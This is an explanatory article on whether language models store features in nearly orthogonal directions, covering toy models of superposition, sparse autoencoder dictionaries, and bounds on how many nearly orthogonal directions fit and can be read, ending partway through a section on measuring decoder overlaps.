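# Do language models store features in nearly orthogonal directions? Testing the claim with sparse autoencoder dictionaries

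## What does the claim say, and what does a sparse autoencoder have to do with it?

Superposition is when a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers proposed it partly to explain how a language model could represent more properties of a text than there are numbers in the lists it computes with. In the usual account, the model stores each feature as a direction in space, and these directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so they rarely interfere with each other. Researchers can check this account with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained on a model's internal numbers, which produce large sets of directions that may be the model's own.

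A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of m numbers for every token. This list is the token's activation at that layer, and m is called the width. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in m-dimensional space, with the numbers as its coordinates. Where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, the coordinates are called neurons.

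A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the sentence mentioning a dog. The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider several definitions. They lean towards defining a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular.

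### Features as directions

Suppose a layer represents d features. On a given input, feature i has a strength fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. It also has a fixed feature direction wᵢ, the vector that the model adds to the activation, scaled by fᵢ, when the feature is present. The activation h is then a sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ

The assumption that real activations have roughly this form is the linear representation hypothesis. Only the last step has to be linear; whether a text is in French may still be a very complicated function of its letters. Networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, which Elhage and colleagues give as a reason to expect the hypothesis to hold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every concept has such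 a direction, from a weak version, in which some concepts do. The weak version has decent support, since simple linear classifiers can read many properties off activations, and adding a direction to an activation often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the months of the year, which in some models lie around a circle in a plane. A single direction with a single strength cannot describe a place on a circle. Superposition needs the weak version to hold only for the features in question.

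Two directions are orthogonal, at right angles, when their inner product is zero. For vectors scaled to length one, the inner product is the cosine similarity, or overlap: 0 for a right angle, 1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions. A space of m dimensions has room for m mutually orthogonal directions and no more, so if d is larger than m, some features must overlap. The cost shows up on reading a feature back. The simplest method takes the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction, which for directions of length one gives

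wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the strength we want. The remaining terms are interference, the error from other active features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. A feature absent from the input contributes nothing, even if its direction overlaps heavily with wᵢ. Sparsity matters because the sum has few terms when only a small number k of the d features are active at once.

Under the superposition hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues, networks represent features as almost-orthogonal directions. This lets them represent more features than exactly orthogonal directions would allow, but adds a little noise. The noise is tolerable because each feature is rarely active and because nonlinear functions can filter out small errors.

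*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single reader (the literature says "decoder") must recover all of them from h to a stated accuracy. The second condition is needed because arbitrary directions usually overlap too. The paper measures accuracy by R², which is one minus the ratio of the reader's mean squared error to the variance of the feature. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a reader that always guesses the average. A set of m or fewer features can meet both conditions, but the hypothesis is about the case where the recoverable features outnumber the m dimensions.

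### Why a mixed-up neuron proves little

People first suspected superposition because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are bound to appear if a model has more features than neurons, but finding them doesn't prove that it does.

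Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with feature directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees turns them into about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and each neuron is now polysemantic because it changes with both features. But the inner product of the two directions is still 0 (−0.5 + 0.5), so the features don't interfere and wᵢ·h still returns each one's strength without error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas the inner products between feature directions stay the same under any rotation.

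Training can also produce mixed neurons for reasons unrelated to crowding. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally likely features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature alone, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. Evidence about neurons therefore can't settle whether features are stored in nearly orthogonal directions, and testing the claim requires examining the feature directions themselves.

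### Two codes small enough to check by hand

Shi and colleagues work through two arrangements that show the drawbacks of overlap. The first stores two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently present with probability p, and has strength 1 when present. The first feature adds +1 to the activation and the second adds −1, so h = f₁ − f₂ and the overlap between the directions is −1, which is as far from orthogonal as two directions can be.

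To read the features back, use a ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Estimate the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). When neither feature is present, h = 0 and both estimates are rightly 0. When only the first is present, h = 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0. When only the second is present, h = −1 and the estimates are 0 and 1. The reader goes wrong only when both are present: they cancel, h = 0, and it reports neither. This happens with probability p², so the mean squared error for each feature is p². The variance of a feature is p(1 − p), which gives

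R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This value is 0.89 when p = 0.1 and 0.99 when p = 0.01. As the features get rarer, a single number comes close to representing both perfectly.

A linear reader, which may only scale h and add a constant, does far worse. Its best possible R² is the squared correlation between the feature and h. The covariance of f₁ with h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is ½, whatever p is. Rarity does not help, because the linear reader has no way to ignore the negative values that the second feature produces. (One practical consequence is that a poor score from a linear classifier is weak evidence that a feature is missing.)

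The second code puts three features in a plane, with their directions at 120 degrees to each other, so every pair has an overlap of −½. Suppose the strengths are never negative and one feature is active with strength t. The inner products with the three directions are then t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which recovers the feature exactly at any strength. If two features are active with equal strength t, the inner products are t/2, t/2 and −t, so the ReLU reader identifies the right features but gives half their strength. A different reader could still recover the correct strengths, since no other pair of directions adds up to the same point with positive weights. If all three features are active at equal strength, their directions sum to zero, so no reader can distinguish the activation from that of an empty input.

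Neither code is nearly orthogonal. When a ReLU reads out the features, a strongly negative overlap is harmless as long as only one feature is active at a time, whereas a modest positive overlap of 0.3 looks the same as a weak presence of the wrong feature. Superposition is therefore different from near-orthogonality, because a model can limit interference by keeping all overlaps close to zero, but it can also do so by placing features opposite each other.

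Positive overlaps can also help if features tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of text, and it gave related words, such as "December" and "Christmas", overlapping directions. Since these two words often appear together, the interference from "December" pushes the estimate for "Christmas" the right way more often than not. The picture of feature directions spreading out to limit overlap comes from settings in which features are independent.

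### What the toy models did

Elhage and colleagues gave the main demonstration that networks can learn such codes through training alone. They used artificial inputs because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Each input is a list of feature strengths, in which each entry is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compresses the list x into m dimensions as h = Wx, where the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. It then reconstructs the list as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a learned offset for each feature. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error multiplied by an importance Iᵢ. For comparison, they trained the same network without the ReLU.

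The network without the ReLU never used superposition. At every level of sparsity, it stored the m most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, the result depended on sparsity. One network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Runs with 20 features in five dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions showed the same pattern.

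Two opposing terms in the loss explain the difference. For the linear network the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's direction. The first sum falls as the network represents more features at full length. The second rises with every overlap, positive or negative, and for a linear network it always outweighs the gain from one feature too many. Adding the ReLU changes the second sum. On inputs with one active feature at strength 1, each of its terms becomes Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)², which is zero whenever the overlap is negative and the offset is not positive. A slightly negative offset also wipes out small positive overlaps, at the price of shrinking the true signal a little.

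The switch between strategies is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues took two features and one dimension, then varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and how often features were active from every input to one in a hundred. The second feature was either not stored, stored alone in the dimension, or stored in the opposite direction to the first, with sharp borders between the regions where each outcome occurred. They compared these results with the calculated loss for each of the three candidate solutions. The best solution changes where two loss curves cross, as in a phase change.

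Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied. They found that the fractions clustered at particular values, each corresponding to a regular geometric shape. The overlaps in the table follow from these shapes.

| Arrangement | Features and dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Overlaps within the figure |
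|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 in 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |

They also found square antiprisms, with eight features in three dimensions. The figures tend to sit in separate subspaces at right angles to one another, so features in different figures do not interfere. This matters when testing the claim by measuring overlaps. If a model stores 60 features as 30 opposite pairs in 30 dimensions, 1,740 of the 1,770 possible pairs of features have an overlap of exactly 0, and the other 30 have an overlap of −1. A summary of typical overlaps would show almost perfect orthogonality and miss the 30 pairs whose features share a dimension.

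Much of this may not carry over to language models, as Elhage and colleagues themselves warned. They thought the geometric figures were partly "too elegant to be true" and probably specific to their set-up, in which features were independent and equally important. They expected superposition itself to generalise but were much less sure about the geometry.

### From known directions to estimated ones

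In the toy models, we can read the directions from the matrix W, but we don't have W for a language model. We have only activations, as many as we want, and the guess that each is a sparse sum of unknown directions. Finding the directions from the sums is an old problem called sparse coding or dictionary learning. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied a simple method for it to language models, as did Cunningham and colleagues independently at about the same time. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from a model with one layer and 512 neurons, and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on them.

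An SAE has n latents, and each latent has two vectors of length m. The encoder direction eᵢ detects something in the activation, and the decoder direction vᵢ puts something back:

zᵢ = σ(eᵢ·(h − c) + aᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ, with each vᵢ of length one

Here aᵢ and c are learned offsets, σ is an activation function such as the ReLU, zᵢ is how strongly latent i is active, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The n decoder directions together form the dictionary. In the original version, training minimises

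‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few latents. Decoder directions must have length one because, as Barez and colleagues explain, the SAE could otherwise halve every zᵢ and double the length of every vᵢ. This would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or using fewer latents.

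The penalty also pulls the strengths of active latents below their proper values. Several later designs avoid this. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the K largest values on each input and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of inputs, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero. A dictionary's L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, which in a TopK SAE is K or very close to it.

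The decoder directions are candidates for the feature directions because the two sums have the same form. The hypothesis has h = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ with few strengths above zero; the SAE builds ĥ from Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ with few latents active. Suppose an input contains one feature only. The activation then lies along wᵢ, and an SAE with a decoder direction along wᵢ can rebuild it with a single latent, while a dictionary without that direction will usually need several. Over billions of inputs, the pressure towards sparse reconstruction should pull decoder directions onto feature directions. The encoder directions have no such tie. An encoder direction's job is to detect its feature amid interference, and it can do that better by leaning away from the feature's neighbours. (The vocabulary is a trap here. What the theory calls a decoder, the rule that reads strengths off the activation, is the SAE's encoder.)

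Bricken and colleagues also preferred this simple method because stronger algorithms for sparse recovery might extract features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is one linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity, which is close to what a model's own layers can compute.

The decoder directions are only candidate feature directions, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately without finding the model's features. For example, when two features often appear together, using one latent for the pair is sparser than using two. The size of a dictionary is not evidence for the claim by itself, because researchers choose it. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. Any dictionary with n above m has more entries than dimensions, so some of its directions must overlap, whatever the model is doing.

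### Three claims in one

People who say that a model stores features in nearly orthogonal directions are usually making three claims, one about geometry, one about number and one about benefit. Each can be true without the others.

The geometric claim is that most pairs of feature directions have an overlap close to 0, within some stated tolerance. Decoder directions provide the most direct test of this claim, because one can compute the overlap between every pair in a dictionary. The claim can be true even without superposition, as with the two rotated features above, whose overlap is exactly 0.

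The claim about number is that some reader can recover more than m features from the activations. Shi and colleagues measure this with the packing degree, the number of recoverable features per dimension. Orthogonal directions can't achieve a packing degree above 1. The two opposite features reach 2 with an overlap of −1, so the claim about number can hold even where the geometric claim fails completely. The packing degree also depends on the reader, and for the same code it is 0 if the reader must be linear and reach an R² above ½.

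The model benefits from nearly orthogonal storage if it does better than it would by keeping fewer features, stored orthogonally, at the same width. In one dimension, the alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and discard the second. If the reader always outputs zero for the discarded feature, the expected squared error is p, compared with 2p² for the opposite pair. At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension cuts the error fiftyfold, but above p = ½ it increases the error. If the reader outputs the discarded feature's average instead of zero, the break-even point drops to ⅓. So the same arrangement of directions can help or hurt, depending on how often features occur. Judging the benefit is harder in a language model, because the model may never use a feature that is readable. Shi and colleagues cite work by Hänni and colleagues in which suitable random one-layer networks, without training,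 already make the conjunction of every pair of inputs approximately readable.

Barez and colleagues write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". They grant that SAEs have extracted millions of latents, many of them easier to interpret than neurons and some with a demonstrable effect on the model's behavior. But dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even without superposition. Studies that don't use SAEs also leave the question open. In one that Shi and colleagues review, Gurnee and colleagues found that no single neuron cleanly detected a certain compound word, while the sum of three neurons detected it almost perfectly. They took this as a sign of superposition in a trained language model, but did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons.

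## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit, and how many can be read at once?

Two directions picked at random in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, whereas in a plane they can meet at any angle. Feature directions could therefore be nearly orthogonal even if training did nothing to make them so, and a test of the geometric claim has to compare their angles with those between random directions.

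### Overlaps between random directions

Suppose u and v are vectors of length one in m dimensions, chosen independently, with every direction equally likely. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change their inner product, so we can assume u lies along the first axis. The inner product u·v is then the first coordinate of v. Its mean is 0 because v and −v are equally likely. The squares of v's m coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same mean, so each averages 1/m. The inner product therefore has variance 1/m, and for large m its distribution is close to normal.

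Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has a width of 2,304. At this width, overlaps between random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√2,304 = 1/48, or about 0.0208, and about two thirds of pairs lie within 1.2 degrees of a right angle.

It is harder to keep every pair in a large set below some tolerance ε, because the set has many pairs and one of them may be unlucky. The chance that a single random overlap exceeds ε in size is at most 2 exp(−mε²/2). A set of n vectors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of their separate chances. This step is the union bound, and it gives a total below n² exp(−mε²/2). If that total is no more than 1, at least one set of n vectors must have every overlap within the tolerance. The condition works out as

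n ≤ exp(mε²/4)

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the same argument for random vectors whose coordinates are each ±1/√m.

| Tolerance ε | Exponent mε²/4 at m = 2,304 | Vectors guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.44 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 5.76 | 317 |
| 0.15 | 12.96 | 425,000 |
| 0.20 | 23.04 | 10 billion |

At a tolerance of 0.1, the guarantee is no help because it promises fewer directions than the 2,304 exactly orthogonal ones the space already holds. It exceeds that number only above a tolerance of about 0.116. The common claim that "exponentially many" nearly orthogonal directions fit is true for a fixed tolerance, but the exponent contains the square of the tolerance, ε². At the width of a real model, a small change in tolerance can therefore move the guaranteed number from hundreds to billions.

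The figure of 317 is also low more because the argument discards too many vectors than because few would fit. Among 16,384 random vectors at this width, about 200 of the 134 million pairs will have an overlap above 0.1. Deleting one vector from each of those pairs leaves more than 16,000, all within the tolerance. Pruning about 660,000 vectors in the same way leaves some 330,000. Garg and colleagues use a theorem that Noga Alon proved in 2003, which implies that the logarithm of n can't exceed mε² log(1/ε) by more than a constant factor, and random choice already gets close to that rate.

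### What the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma adds

Elhage and colleagues support the "exponentially many" claim with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. For any n points in a space of any dimension, and any permitted distortion η between 0 and 1, the lemma says that if m is larger than 8 ln(n)/η², some linear map into m dimensions multiplies every squared distance between the points by a factor between 1 − η and 1 + η. (Textbooks differ on the constant 8.) Nearly orthogonal directions come from applying the lemma to the origin and n orthogonal unit vectors in n dimensions. The map barely changes lengths and distances, so it barely changes angles, and the overlaps between the mapped vectors are at most 2η/(1 − η).

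The growth is exponential again, but the guarantee is far weaker. For a tolerance of 0.2, the distortion η has to be 1/11, and at width 2,304 the lemma then guarantees only nine directions, compared with ten billion from the union bound. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, finds the same problem at width 768, where a tolerance of one third guarantees only about 13 directions even though the space has 768 orthogonal axes. The guarantee is this weak because the lemma preserves the distances within any set of points, which is much more than the question requires. The lemma explains why the number grows exponentially, but it is too loose to estimate how many directions fit in a particular model.

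### How far a deliberate arrangement can beat chance

Training might push directions further apart than chance would. For the average overlap, however, there is very little to gain. Put the inner products between all n directions into an n × n table, the Gram matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. The directions lie in m dimensions, so at most m of the eigenvalues differ from zero. The squares of m numbers with a fixed total n have their smallest sum when the numbers are equal, and that sum is n²/m. It also equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table, and the diagonal contributes n of it. The squared overlaps between different directions therefore add up to at least

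n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m

Dividing the smallest possible sum of squared overlaps by the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries and taking the square root gives the smallest possible root-mean-square overlap, √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). The largest overlap can't be smaller than the root mean square, so this is also a lower bound on the largest overlap. Shi and colleagues credit this result, the Welch bound, to a 1974 paper by Welch.

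For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the minimum root-mean-square overlap is 0.0193. Random directions have 0.0208, so the best possible arrangement is only 7% better than chance. For 65,536 directions, the difference is less than 2%. A root-mean-square overlap of 0.02 in a dictionary of this size is about what random directions would give, even though it looks impressively orthogonal.

A set of directions can have the lowest total squared overlap possible for its size and still contain pairs that are far from orthogonal. A set reaches this minimum whenever it spreads evenly over all the dimensions, and mathematicians call such a set a tight frame. For example, listing each of 2,304 orthogonal axes twice gives 4,608 directions that reach the minimum, although each direction has an overlap of 1 with its duplicate.

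Optimisation can reduce the largest overlap much more than the average. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.12, six times the Welch bound. Luisto started from random vectors and moved them apart by gradient descent on an energy that penalises close pairs. The best set of 8,000 vectors in 2,048 dimensions had a largest overlap of 0.0525, compared with about 0.12 for random vectors. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, penalised the largest overlaps more steeply and reduced the maximum further. The formula Guha fitted to these results gives about 0.03 for Luisto's case and 0.033 for 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions. If training had spread a model's feature directions apart, the effect would appear in the largest overlaps, since the average could hardly have moved.

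### Why pairwise angles do not settle readability

Interference adds up over all the active features, so a feature can be unreadable even if its direction is nearly orthogonal to every other. Suppose a model of width 2,304 stores 16,384 features in random directions and an input activates k = 100 of them, each at strength 1. Reading an absent feature by taking the inner product wᵢ·h should give 0. It gives the sum of 100 overlaps instead, each with variance 1/m. If they are independent, the variances add, and the typical size of the error is

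√(k/m) = 10/48 ≈ 0.21

An error of 0.21 against a signal of 1 causes many mistakes when there are thousands of features to check. Suppose the reader reports a feature as present when its inner product exceeds 0.5. An absent feature passes this threshold when its interference is more than 2.4 standard deviations above zero, which happens about 0.8% of the time. With 16,284 absent features, this produces roughly 133 false alarms, more than the 100 features that are active. Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves about one false alarm, but the reader then misses about 17 of the active features.

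Arranging the directions better would hardly help. When the active features are a random selection, the variance of the interference is k times the mean squared overlap. The Welch argument sets a minimum for that overlap, at which the typical error would be 0.19 instead of 0.21. Giving the reader its own vectors, separate from the feature directions, doesn't help much either. Shi and colleagues show that, for a tight frame and features that vary independently and equally, the best linear reader has d/m times the squared error of the reader that uses the feature directions themselves, which is 7.1 times lower here. But the best reader is the same reader with all its outputs divided by 7.1, so telling present features from absent ones is exactly as hard as before.

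Interference can be much larger in the worst case than in the typical one. It can never exceed k times the largest overlap, but for this set that bound is 100 × 0.12 = 12, or twelve times the signal, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The bound is about twice the true worst case, since interference would be about 5.9 if the 100 active features were the ones that overlap most with feature i. Using the bound to guarantee errors below 0.5 would limit an input to four active features, and even if every overlap equaled the Welch bound, the limit would be only 25.

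The relevant figure for a language model depends on which features its texts activate together. The estimate of 0.21 assumes that which features are active together is unrelated to how much their directions overlap. If related features have overlapping directions and tend to occur together, as in the word-compression network of Prieto and colleagues, the overlaps no longer cancel as random ones do.

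### The width that different readers need

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear reader to recover all d features to within an error δ, even in the worst case. The bound must hold for every input with at most k active features, whatever their strengths between −1 and 1. They allow any choice of feature directions and linear reader.

For a width that is sufficient, they take random directions whose overlaps all stay below δ/k, so that k of them can't add up to more than δ. Putting ε = δ/k into the union bound gives

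m = 4k² ln(d)/δ²

At fixed k, the number of features still grows exponentially with the width, and Garg and colleagues take this as theoretical support for superposition. With ten active features out of a million and an error of 0.5, the formula gives a width of about 22,000. But with 100 active features out of 16,384, it gives 1.55 million, far more than the 16,384 dimensions needed to give each feature its own.

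Garg and colleagues prove that the width must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(d/k) for any choice of directions and readers, so the k² is not specific to this construction. Their proof uses the matrix of inner products between every reader vector and every feature direction. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank can't exceed m. By Alon's theorem, a large matrix of low rank with such a diagonal must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal. They apply this to every subset of about d/(4k) features and find that each contains a pair that interferes by more than δ/k. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that there are enough such pairs for at least one feature to have 2k interfering partners. At least k of those partners push the feature's reading in the same direction. An input that activates exactly k of these produces an error above δ, which violates the requirement.

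Adding a threshold or a ReLU after the linear step doesn't change this growth rate for features that are either on or off. The earlier code with two features in one dimension doesn't contradict this, because its high score was an average. The rare input with both features present has little effect on an average, but it matters when every input must be read accurately. The lower bound comes without a numerical constant, and for k = 100 and δ = 0.5 its conditions hold only when there are more than 20 million features. Garg and colleagues consider this restriction harmless because they have in mind a k comparable to log d, but log d is only about 10 for 16,384 features.

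Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, argues that a network needs to read only the inputs it actually receives. The paper's guarantee concerns one set of k active features, fixed before the directions are drawn at random. If p is the permitted chance of failure and the activation contains no other noise, a width of (2k/δ²) ln(2d/p) is enough. This width grows with k instead of k² because the overlaps now mostly cancel. Vompa checked a closely related estimate in simulations with up to 24 active features and widths up to 512, running 40,000 trials for each setting. The estimate matched the failure rates well where failures were rare. The simulations also used random directions, so they test the algebra but not whether a trained model's features behave like random ones. Taken at face value, the guarantee allows 19 active features at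 width 2,304, with an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure.

A method that isn't restricted to a single linear step can recover far more features at once. Sparse optimisation, which is used in compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements), considers every list of feature strengths that reproduces the activation exactly and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Shi and colleagues cite 2006 work by Candès and others showing that this recovers every k-sparse list exactly at a width of order k log(d/k). A counting argument makes the formula plausible. Naming which 100 of 16,384 features are active takes about 875 bits, or less than half a bit for each of 2,304 dimensions, so the activation has ample room for this information and the difficulty is in recovering it.

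| What the reader must do | Sufficient width | With k = 100, d = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Read each feature from its own dimension | d | 16,384 |
| Read every input linearly, error below 0.5 | 4k² ln(d)/δ² | 1,550,000 |
| Read one given set of active features linearly, error below 0.5, 1% chance of failure | (2k/δ²) ln(2d/p) | 12,000 |
| Recover every input exactly by sparse optimisation | C k ln(d/k) | 510 × C |

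The constant C depends on the directions, and a width of 2,304 would be enough if C were below about 4.5. Sparse optimisation also needs every small group of directions to be nearly orthogonal as a group, not just in pairs, so that no sparse combination comes close to cancelling out. The earlier code with three directions in a plane fails this test because the three sum to zero. Random directions pass it with high probability once the space is wide enough. We can't tell from a list of pairwise overlaps whether a language model's features have this property.

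A standard SAE encoder counts as a linear reader in this comparison because it has a single linear step. Vompa points to a proof that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can carry out iterative sparse recovery over several layers. A model that did this could store its features more densely than a standard SAE can read.

### Readable features in nearly parallel directions

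So far, the reader and the stored feature have mostly shared a direction. Garg and colleagues show what can happen when they don't. Suppose there are nearly orthogonal unit vectors cᵢ, one for each feature, and two more unit vectors, a and b, that are nearly orthogonal to all of them and to each other. Feature i is stored along cᵢ + 3a and read with cᵢ + 3b. The inner product of a reader with its own feature is still about 1, and with any other feature about 0, because the a and b parts contribute almost nothing. But any two feature directions now have an overlap of about 0.9, because they share the large component 3a, and each reader has an overlap of only 0.1 with the feature it reads.

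Features can therefore be read linearly as long as each feature's direction is nearly orthogonal to the vectors used to read the other features, even if the directions are not nearly orthogonal to each other.

The example depends on long vectors, each about 3.2 units. Rescaling the feature directions to length 1, as SAEs do with their decoder directions, doesn't help, because the readers would then need a length of 10 and would amplify any noise in the activation accordingly. Garg and colleagues prove that if neither the feature directions nor the readers are longer than 1, then as the permitted error goes to zero, each reader must line up with its own feature and the overlaps between different features must vanish. At realistic errors, the theorem still allows overlaps of up to 0.55 when the permitted error is 0.1, and up to 0.15 when it is 0.01.

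For dictionaries, the overlaps between decoder directions and the amount of interference must therefore be measured separately. Measuring interference requires the inner products of each encoder direction with the other latents' decoder directions.

### An estimate of capacity from token embeddings

Guha tries to calculate how many nearly orthogonal directions particular models have room for. Such a calculation needs a tolerance, and Guha takes it from the embedding matrix, the table of vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. The tolerance is the mean overlap between pairs of token embeddings plus two standard deviations. Guha assumes that pairs above this value are mostly related tokens, such as "cat" and "Cat", while those below it show how much accidental overlap the model accepts. The second ingredient is the formula fitted to the optimised sets,

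n = m exp(mε²/1.293)

which predicts their largest overlaps with an average error of about 8%. It also correctly allows exactly m directions when the tolerance is zero. For Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta with a width of 4,096, the measured tolerance is 0.0645, and a version of the formula with four fitted constants gives a capacity of 40 million directions.

That number depends heavily on the choice of formula. The simpler formula above fits the optimised sets almost as well but gives 2.2 billion for the same model, about fifty times more. Both estimates extrapolate from sets of at most 32,000 vectors. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models.

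The comparisons also have a problem because the tolerance and the formula measure different things. The formula describes the largest overlap in a set, while the tolerance is the mean plus two standard deviations, a level that roughly 2% of pairs exceed. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is more than ten million pairs. Overlaps between random vectors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m, so their tolerance is 2/√m however many vectors there are. At width 4,096 that is 0.031, half of Llama 2 7B's value, so by this measure random vectors are more orthogonal than the trained embeddings. Guha had concluded the opposite, that training packs embeddings more tightly than chance, after calculating that only about 277 random vectors fit at a tolerance of 0.0645. But that calculation requires every overlap to stay below 0.0645, and the trained embeddings don't meet that requirement either.

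The mismatch also produces higher estimates for models with less orthogonal embeddings. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have a width of 8,192, so their spaces have equal room for directions. Guha estimates 8 × 10¹⁵ directions for Llama 2 and 4 × 10⁷ for Llama 3.1, purely because the measured tolerance is 0.0996 in Llama 2 and 0.0441 in Llama 3.1.

Guha also assumes that embeddings can stand in for features, a step the paper calls a hypothesis. Its argument is that both live in the same space and that the model's weights act on both through inner products. The evidence for this is poor. Guha gives no estimate for the 14 of 45 models whose tolerance is above 0.2, including Gemma 2 2B at 0.35. Luisto measured an average overlap of 0.27 between the token embeddings of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, where random vectors would average 0. In models with separate tables for input and output tokens,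 Guha found that the two vectors for the same token are largely orthogonal, which suggests that the input geometry doesn't simply persist through the layers. Luisto also suggests that a token's embedding is probably a mixture of several feature directions rather than a single one.

Training also puts less pressure on token embeddings to be nearly orthogonal. Each position in a text holds exactly one token, so two token embeddings are never added together at the input and can't interfere with each other there. Deeper in the model, a feature may be added to a hundred others in the same activation, where overlapping directions interfere.

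## How are the overlaps between decoder directions measured, and what has been found?

Anyone who downloads a dictionary can compute all of its overlaps in a few minutes. The first step is to rescale every decoder direction to length one, since not all dictionaries come that way. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* repeats the work of Bricken and colleagues on a small open model, but a bug let the lengths drift during training. The second step is to run the SAE over a long sample of text and drop the dead latents, which never fire. If the remaining directions are the columns of a matrix V, the overlaps are the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix VᵀV. For 16,384 latents there are 134 million different overlaps, so the last step is to summarise them.

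Dead latents can make a dictionary look either more or less orthogonal than its live latents are. A latent that died early may still point near its random starting direction, which makes the dictionary look more orthogonal. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found the opposite case in Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. In some of these dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had an overlap above 0.97 with another latent. In the one dictionary they inspected, which had about 262,000 latents, every one of these near-duplicates was dead, meaning it had not fired once in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the surviving partners fired on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether one of two latents died during training because the two had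 come too close, but they have no firm explanation.

Researchers also choose how rarely a latent must fire to count as dead. In the replication, about 60% of the 16,384 latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Removing them lowered the score for how well the SAE preserved the model's predictions only from 92% to 91%. Statistics over all latents that ever fire would therefore mostly describe latents that contribute almost nothing.

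### Which summary to report

The mean overlap is the easiest summary and the least informative. The inner products between all n directions, including each with itself, add up to the squared length of their sum, so

mean overlap = (‖v₁ + … + vₙ‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

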